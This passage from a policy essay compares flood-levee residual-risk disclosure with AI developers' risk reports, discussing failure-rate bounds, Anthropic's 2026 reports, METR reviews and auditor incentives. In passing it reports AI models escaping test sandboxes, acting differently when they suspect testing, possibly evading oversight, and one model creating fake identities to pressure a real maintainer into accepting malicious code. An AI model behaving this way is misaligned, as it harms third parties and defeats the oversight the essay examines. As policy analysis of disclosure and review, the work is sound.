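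In the worst case, those runs would provide no evidence about the failure rate. If that were true of 96% of 10,000 clean tests, only 400 would count, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3 to 75 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, the upper bound would be 7,500 failures a day instead of 300. This calculation is deliberately extreme, since a model that suspects a test may still behave much as usual.

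Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse. Some of the Claude models that attacked real systems believed that everything around them was simulated. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, but that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test rate for the effect of this awareness.

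### Stating risk at several levels of use

The Army Corps of Engineers' 1962 survey gave the remaining yearly damage in the Citrus area of New Orleans at two levels of exposure, before and after the area filled up. An AI developer could do the same with levels of use. After 10,000 clean and representative tests, the upper bounds would be:

| Uses a day | Failures a day, at most |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 |
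| 10,000 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 30 |
| 1 million | 300 |

The statement could also name the level at which it lapses:

highest level of use = tolerable failures a day ÷ upper bound on the failure rate

If no one will accept more than 30 failures a day, this statement applies only up to 100,000 uses a day. Beyond that, the developer would need more evidence or a better safeguard. With 100,000 tests without a failure, the limit would rise to a million uses a day.

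Each kind of use needs its own limit, because a limit on total use would miss a shift towards unattended work. The statement should also lapse if the developer gives the model new permissions, even if use hasn't grown. A warning level set below the limit, like the Dutch "alert value" for dikes, would give the developer time to run more tests before use reaches the limit. Jones and colleagues suggest that continuous forecasts could show how much longer a system can stay in use at low risk.

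Real use can supply some of the missing evidence. A developer could hold the system at 10,000 uses a day, and nine days without a failure would add 90,000 uses to the original 10,000 tests. But this works only if monitoring would have caught a failure. If it catches only half of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is twice as high. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, so recorded failures could fall only because monitors are catching fewer of them.

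## What an honest statement of AI residual risk would say

None of the main AI rules in force in late 2026 requires developers to tell the public how many failures to expect at a given level of use.

### What the rules require

The table sets the AI rules beside the EU's rules for medical devices, which are more direct.

| Rule | What the company has to state | Who receives it | Status in late 2026 |
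|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Expected accuracy, known circumstances that could lead to harm, and how people should oversee the system | Organisations that use the system | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, the safety margin, and the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold | The EU's AI Office (the public gets at most a summary) | Voluntary |
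| California's SB 53 | A summary of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk | The public | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency | The sum of all unmitigated risks | Buyers and end users | Voluntary |
| EU medical device rules | Any residual risks | Users, with information to pass on to patients | In force since 2021 |

The AI Act sets a test for residual risk in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the developer to reduce the risks until what remains, from each hazard and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no limit comparable to the Dutch 1 in 100,000, and the developer makes the initial judgement. The developer must also test the system against thresholds fixed in advance, including probabilities, so it should have figures,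 but Article 9 doesn't require it to publish them. The instructions for using a hiring system go to the employer, not the applicant.

Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. It could therefore exclude a risk that nobody knows how to reduce, but a residual-risk statement would need to include such a risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. It also bans false or misleading statements about such risks. The ban is useful, but it may encourage vagueness, because it is hard to prove false a claim that a risk is "low".

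### Anthropic's ratings in 2026

Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, and it publishes a separate assessment, called a system card, with each new model.

In February Anthropic published a report that rated four catastrophic risks in words, not numbers. It gave the rating "very low but not negligible" to sabotage by its models and to their use in making known types of chemical or biological weapons. The report used "catastrophic" for harms such as a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and left the definition in California's SB 53 to separate documents. An incident that killed 100 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but not necessarily under Anthropic's definition, so "very low" is not an estimate of how likely such an incident is.

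The February report does consider exposure. Anthropic thought serious sabotage very unlikely if unreliable models worked only under close human review, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with little oversight. However, Anthropic knew less about how outsiders used Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the report, than about its own use, so the report is less informative about customers' use, the setting that matters most to them.

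The August report runs to 186 pages. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it divides the risk from misalignment (roughly, a model acting in ways that a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable) into several kinds, and applies the same formula to each:

expected harm = probability of the misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

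This is close to the formula for flood risk. Mowshowitz accepts it as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the terms, which Anthropic describes in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Judgement of its likelihood or harm | Would safeguards limit a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, appearing only in some contexts | Low expected harm | Likely |
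| Unknown, appearing in many contexts | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |

Readers can't calculate the residual risk from the words "somewhat likely" and "very unlikely". Suppose "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards work. The chance of a catastrophe that they fail to stop is then 1 in 250 if "very unlikely" means 1 in 100, but 1 in 25,000 if it means 1 in 10,000. Even the outside reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), had only the report itself to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

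Raising a risk rating because the evidence has got weaker is good practice. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's claims together implied a very low risk, but the company raised its rating to "low" because it had become less certain. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed this uncertainty to the recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident than before about an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

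The August rating leaves out many risks that a customer would care about. Mowshowitz notes that cyberattacks are not among its core threats, and that it excludes sloppy code and "honest mistakes". An agent that deletes a company's records by mistake does as much damage as one that deletes them deliberately.

Readers can also miss an error in a one-word rating. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk rating in the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the document. Less than two months later, the company raised its rating to "low".

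The February report omitted a more serious gap. It listed real-time filters among Anthropic's protections against biological weapons, but those filters did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, which limits the danger. Still, anyone reading the report in February would have assumed wider protection than there was.

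Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one model in two versions that November. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is for approved organisations. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the misalignment rating stayed "low". Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the rating, but described such ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes".

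In one biological test, for example, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic decided that the new model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what result would have changed the decision.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape its sandbox (an isolated test environment) in controlled tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

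Such a test is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure the chance of a break-out in ordinary use. Suppose an agent misuses a password in 3% of test scenarios that leave one within its reach, and behaves the same way for customers. If 1 real task in 1,000 leaves a password within reach, the agent will misuse one in about 30 tasks in a million. If 1 task in 10 does, it will misuse one in about 3,000 in a million. The developer can measure the 3%, but only the customer can find out how often its tasks leave a password within reach.

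Some published test results probably make a model look more dangerous than the product customers get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when acting as an agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. But the testers left off the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Like FEMA's old "without-levee" maps, such a test shows the hazard without the safeguards, and a residual-risk statement also needs a result with them in place.

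The recommendations in both risk reports are for the AI industry. This suits documents meant to help outsiders judge Anthropic's conduct, but a hospital or small business would need a different document to know what to do.

### What to include

An honest statement of residual risk should begin with what the protection doesn't cover. The Corps' 1962 estimate for New Orleans made no allowance for walls failing early, which happened in four places in 2005. In Stockton, estate agents correctly told two buyers that their house was outside the mapped floodplain, but it was below sea level and behind a levee. An AI developer would need to list where a filter does not run, which kinds of harm nobody has tested for, and any errors it has defined as outside the rating.

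The statement should give the chance of a failure and the harm from it separately. Mol and colleagues found that Dutch homeowners misjudged the two in opposite directions, so a single score could leave both mistakes in place. For AI, the statement should give the chance as a rate, such as failures per thousand tasks, and describe the harm in both a typical case and a bad one. The bad case should allow for a shared flaw that affects many customers on the same day.

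Every estimate also assumes some level of exposure. In 1962 the Corps estimated the risk for Citrus both before and after the area was built up. Expected failures rise in proportion to use, so a statement of AI risk should give the number of uses it assumes. It should also give the system's permissions and say what a person checks.

Levee risk estimates go out of date, as at Natomas, where the Corps withdrew its certification, and AI risk estimates can go out of date within weeks. A statement about an AI system should name the events that would make it invalid, such as a new version, a new permission or an isolation failure, and explain how anyone would notice them. In the tests that let Claude models reach real companies, nobody noticed for months that the isolation was missing. The EU's code of practice already asks developers to report the conditions under which their reasoning would no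 longer hold, though mainly to regulators.

The statement should also tell readers what they can do about the risk. In the Redfin trial, flood scores changed buyers' behaviour only where there were safer homes nearby. People using an AI agent often have good options, such as withholding a permission, capping what the agent can spend or keeping a backup.

The flood evidence supports some of these items better than others. Disasters and engineering records show why coverage, exposure and expiry matter for an accurate estimate. Most of the evidence that people respond to the information comes from house buyers.

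### A specimen

The product, the company and all the figures in this example are invented.

> **Tallyfold 3.2: the risk that remains (invented example)**
>
> Tallyfold reads your invoices and pays them from your bank account. We check for duplicate invoices and altered bank details, but not whether you received the goods. We have tested only invoices in English. In tests on 60,000 invoices like those our customers receive, Tallyfold made 12 wrong payments, or 1 in 5,000. The true rate could be as high as 1 in 3,000. If you pay 500 invoices a month, you can expect one or two wrong payments a year, typically of about £400. Tallyfold also paid 7 of 200 forged invoices that imitated existing suppliers. A faulty update could affect many customers on the same day. We assume that one of your staff approves every new supplier and every payment over £1,000. Without approval, Tallyfold can pay out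 at most £5,000 a day. This statement lapses if you remove an approval step or raise the daily limit, when we release a new version, or on 30 June 2027. We will email you if wrong payments across all customers exceed 1 in 3,000. You can set the daily limit to an amount you could afford to lose, compare payments with your bank statement every week, and stop all payments by pressing Pause.

The "1 in 3,000" is an upper limit calculated from the test results. Twelve failures in 60,000 tests are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average of up to about 19 failures per 60,000, or roughly 1 in 3,000.

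Wrong payments are an easy case because they are common enough to count and their cost is clear. For catastrophes, which nobody can count this way, the section on likelihood would have to give a judgement, the main claims behind it and the evidence that would overturn those claims. Anthropic's August report contains much of this material. One limitation it lists is that Anthropic's models might be better at evading oversight than the company believes. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic concedes that many of the report's other claims would then fail. Readers would benefit from seeing this beside the word "low" rather than dozens of pages later.

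### Whether disclaimers change reliance

The warning most people see is much shorter. Under its text box, ChatGPT displays a line saying that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This doesn't help users decide which answers to check. It is true of every AI system, just as California's sentence about reducing but not eliminating risk is true of every levee.

A 2025 study by Sonali Sharma and colleagues found that the share of language models' answers to medical questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. How much this decline matters depends on whether the disclaimers worked.

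Specific expressions of doubt can help. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, and some of the participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

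A 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues was less encouraging. In it, 400 people answered difficult logic and estimation problems alone, then answered again after seeing a language model's advice. Some saw a disclaimer about relying on the model, while others saw advice with the uncertain parts highlighted or with the answer left implicit. These changes made people rely less on wrong advice but generally did not make them better at judging when to rely on the model.

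Suppose an AI system gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and users accept 90% of each, or 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones. If a general disclaimer lowers acceptance to 70% of each, they accept 63 right answers and 7 wrong ones. The disclaimer leads them to reject 2 more wrong answers, but also 18 more right ones. A warning that appears mainly on doubtful answers could do better, but only if the system can identify them.

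These experiments tested answers to questions, not decisions about what an agent may do. A residual-risk statement might work better when customers make those decisions, because they can set a spending limit without knowing which payment will go wrong. A company could test this by showing the statement to a random half of new customers and comparing the limits the two halves choose.

### Objections

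Some experts would object that putting a number on a poorly understood risk is false precision. The levees at Minot were designed for an exact flow, and the 2011 flood was nearly six times as large. The objection is strong for catastrophic misalignment, because any figure would rest mostly on judgement and many readers would take it for a measurement. But describing the risk in words hides the same uncertainty, and a developer can at least publish the range each word stands for, as EU medicine leaflets do. In those leaflets, a "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, and a "rare" one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The objection is weak for ordinary failures that a developer can count, as long as the statement gives the margin of error and the test conditions.

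A list of gaps could also help attackers. If Anthropic had known in February that its filters were off for contractors, announcing it before fixing the problem would have been reckless. A developer can publish how often attacks succeed without explaining how they work, and describe a specific gap after fixing it. Some details will have to stay secret, and the February report has a redacted appendix. When a developer withholds details, it should disclose that something is missing and whether the missing material would change the rating.

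Warning fatigue is a stronger objection to the line under the text box than to a longer statement that people rarely see. Users see that line in every conversation, usually when nothing has gone wrong. The Colorado survey of floodplain homeowners suggests that timing matters, since most had learned of the risk only after making an offer. With an AI agent, the customer makes the equivalent decision when giving it access to a bank account or turning off an approval step. A short warning at that point, with a link to the rest of the statement, would interrupt people less and could still affect the decision.

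The most serious objection is that a statement can shift blame to users. Lee traces American flood disclosure forms partly to estate agents who wanted to pass liability to sellers, and an AI developer could likewise use a list of precautions as a defence after an accident. Spending two minutes on each of the specimen firm's 500 monthly invoices would take nearly 17 hours, so an instruction to check everything would protect the developer more than the customer. Article 9 of the AI Act sets a better order of duties, in which the developer must first reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what it can't eliminate. The developer must also inform the organisations that use the system and, where appropriate, train them. A statement that followed this order would include only precautions users can realistically take, and would leave the developer responsible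 for the rest.

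## Who should state the residual risk

Whoever builds a protection usually knows the most about its weak points, but also gains the most from calling it safe. An outsider is easier to believe but may see only what the builder chooses to show.

### What the builder knows

The Next Web reports that Anthropic itself disclosed, in its August risk report, that its biological-weapon filters had been off for contractors' chats. An outsider could hardly have discovered this from the company's published documents. Mowshowitz, at first sceptical of such reports, credits the company with revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose. But the February report had listed those filters as a protection, and for six months nobody outside the company could correct it.

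A developer can also update a statement faster than anyone else. The August report covers the period up to 15 July, and Anthropic published it on 14 August. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published its last review of the report 83 days later, on 5 November. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

The developer has reason to be vague about the risk as well as reassuring. If there is an accident, a lawyer could use either a frank admission of risk or a false promise of safety against the company. A word such as "low" is legally safer than either.

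Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, according to Anthropic's list of contents. Claude may well catch mistakes in the argument, but its review is not an independent check, because the report assesses Anthropic's own models.

### Three flood arrangements

Governments have divided this work differently for levees.

| | Who assesses the levee | Who checks the assessment | How residents hear |
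|---|---|---|---|
| US accreditation | An engineer working for the levee's owner, or a federal agency | FEMA, from the documents | Indirectly, through the flood map |
| California's notice | Mostly local and federal agencies | The notice law requires no separate check | A letter from the state |
| Netherlands | The water board that manages the dike | The national inspectorate, ILT | Published results and the minister's letters to parliament |

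In the United States, a town that wants its levee accredited usually has to pay the engineer who certifies it. This gives the town a reason to prefer a lenient engineer, though no one seems to have published a count of how often certificates are too generous. An engineer who signs a false certificate risks losing their licence. Under federal rules, the certificate means that the design follows sound engineering practice for the 100-year flood and does not guarantee performance, which is less assurance than residents might expect.

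A federal certifier can have a conflict of interest too. The Army Corps of Engineers certified the rebuilt levees of New Orleans, which it had designed and built. But the Corps withdrew its certification at Natomas, even though nearly all building there stopped as a result.

After Hurricane Katrina, the Army Corps of Engineers' own task force was more reliable on how the floodwalls failed than on whether the Corps should have known they could fail. It blamed some of the breaches on faulty foundation design, which was an unwelcome finding for the agency. But it also suggested that this kind of failure was new, which an independent team disputed.

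California's state government has a different motive, because the Yuba River ruling gave it good reason to warn people. But its liability gives it more reason to prove that it sent a warning than to make the warning informative. It also depends on other agencies for much of what it knows about individual levees.

Dutch water boards assess their own dikes, and 62% of sections failed in the first national assessment under the new standards, so self-assessment can produce unfavourable results. But the boards have a financial reason to find faults. A dike generally has to fail its assessment to qualify for the national strengthening programme, in which a board has typically paid about a tenth of the cost of its own project. The government and the other boards pay the rest.

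That incentive could help explain why Dutch researchers think the calculated flood probabilities are too high, although cautious engineering methods would also produce overestimates. An inspector therefore has to look for exaggerated weakness as well as exaggerated strength.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors paid by the firms they audit comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants there with the state's pollution regulator. They published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

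For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. If both figures describe the same 100 plants, the auditors passed 93, and at least 52 of them, more than half of those that passed, were over the limit.

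In the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come just from using more honest auditors.

The trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. A 2016 study by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill gives some evidence that who pays matters. In nearly 17,000 audits of factory working conditions, auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid than when its customer did. But the study was not randomised, and factories willing to pay for an audit may have had better conditions.

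Gujarat's system of repeat measurements would work mainly for failures that people can count. Smoke is easier to check than a levee or an AI model because a second team can measure it again soon afterwards. Someone could also repeat a developer's test of how often an agent pays a forged invoice, but there is no instrument for checking whether a catastrophe is "very unlikely".

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

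METR avoids the simplest form of the Gujarat problem because donations fund it. AI companies do give it access to their models, along with free tokens, the units in which they sell AI use.

METR's reviews have pressured Anthropic to change what it publishes. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on sabotage and expected Anthropic to update the public version. In May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about models automating AI research. One objection, in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. METR again expected the company to revise its report.

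The same subject caused a sharper dispute in November. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

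*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a rate of 1.97.

The public wording on that indicator was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would not have guessed that the figure was within 2% of the threshold, or that Anthropic thought the threshold might already have been passed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

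Shortly before this, Anthropic had told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models. METR's criticism may have hastened this change, but the earlier filing suggests it was already coming. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, which may also have encouraged Anthropic to be direct.

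### What METR could not publish

Readers have to take much of METR's own work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers when a redaction mattered, but could not show them the redacted material. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

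Redactions had mattered less in some earlier work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported that no redactions had affected its conclusions apart from the exceptions it noted. Anthropic also redacted nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. The most likely reason for the difference is that information on the speed of research is valuable to competitors. If so, outside findings may be hardest to verify on the questions where companies compete most.

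*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes other limits that METR disclosed. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for about eleven weeks. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

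In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly says no. The objections include METR's small staff, its friendships with people at AI companies and the cash value of its free tokens. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through the RAND Corporation, to a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so its future need not depend on any single $10 million grant.

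The November reviews are evidence against the idea that METR simply tells Anthropic what it wants to hear, though they can't show whether METR softened or dropped other criticisms. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but Anthropic invited it in and can ask it to leave. In Gujarat, the remedy was to stop factories from choosing their own auditors.

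The terms of outside review have improved since Jurkovic and colleagues worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. A veto casts doubt even on published reviews, because readers can't know about any that the company blocked. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto under terms announced in October. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access to internal tools, though the company can still require some redactions.

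Each outsider given access to sensitive information is another possible source of a leak. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, but believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

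### Government testers and audit laws

A government tester does not need a developer's money, but it may need the developer's cooperation, and it can have its own mistakes to explain. During the UK AI Security Institute's test that summer, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute then investigated the incident, which its own test had caused, and reported no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic, whose model had taken these actions, published a separate account. Neither organisation was neutral, but readers could at least compare their accounts.

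Most legal requirements for outside checks are weaker than the word "audit" suggests. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't make them use any. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it. For most high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, developers will assess their own compliance. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models calls for independent evaluation of the most advanced ones, with exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but they could abandon that pledge more easily than a legal duty.

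Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. When Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers for a 2024 study, they found published audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the hiring decision. But employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, which makes the law easy to avoid.

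### Dividing the work

A better arrangement would have the builder write the statement, an outsider check it and publish any disagreement, and a public body pass both to the people exposed to the risk. This uses the builder's knowledge without giving the builder the final say.

Dividing the work does not by itself ensure that anyone states the residual risk. American levee accreditation already involves an owner, an engineer and FEMA, but they mainly establish whether the levee meets the 100-year standard. All three can do their jobs properly without telling a homeowner how deep the water would be after a breach.

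The outsider also needs evidence beyond the builder's text. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could assess its reasoning but were unlikely to find facts it left out. The November team had internal data and interviews, which made its disagreement much more informative. The team's criticism should appear beside the original claim, because someone who read the August report might not look for a correction on METR's website in November.

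Redactions are easier to accept if a public body can read the redacted text. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and for what the company knows. A less drastic option is for a regulator to routinely receive the unredacted text and confirm publicly whether the missing parts would change the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's trust, which helps choose its board, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

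The public body matters most for people who are not customers. The software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressured had no contract with Anthropic and no reason to read its risk reports. California sends its letters to landowners because they too may have no dealings with the agency that maintains their levee. A small public office might know less about AI than the developer or the evaluator, so it should pass on their statements, including any disagreements, rather than combine them into its own estimate.

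Sharing the work can also make it unclear who is responsible. After an accident, the developer could cite the evaluator's approval, while the evaluator could say it never received some of the data. The law could prevent this by keeping the developer liable for a false statement even if an outside evaluator had checked it.

A review like METR's, which took half a person-year on one question, may be reasonable for a handful of leading developers but would be too expensive for thousands of firms selling tools that pay invoices or sort job applications. A regulator could instead adapt the Gujarat approach by choosing a random sample of these firms each year, assigning the evaluators itself and repeating the published tests. If it checked 1 firm in 20, the penalty would have to exceed £1 million to deter a firm that stood to gain £50,000 from a false failure rate, assuming that a check always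 exposed the falsehood. If checks sometimes missed it, the penalty would have to be higher.
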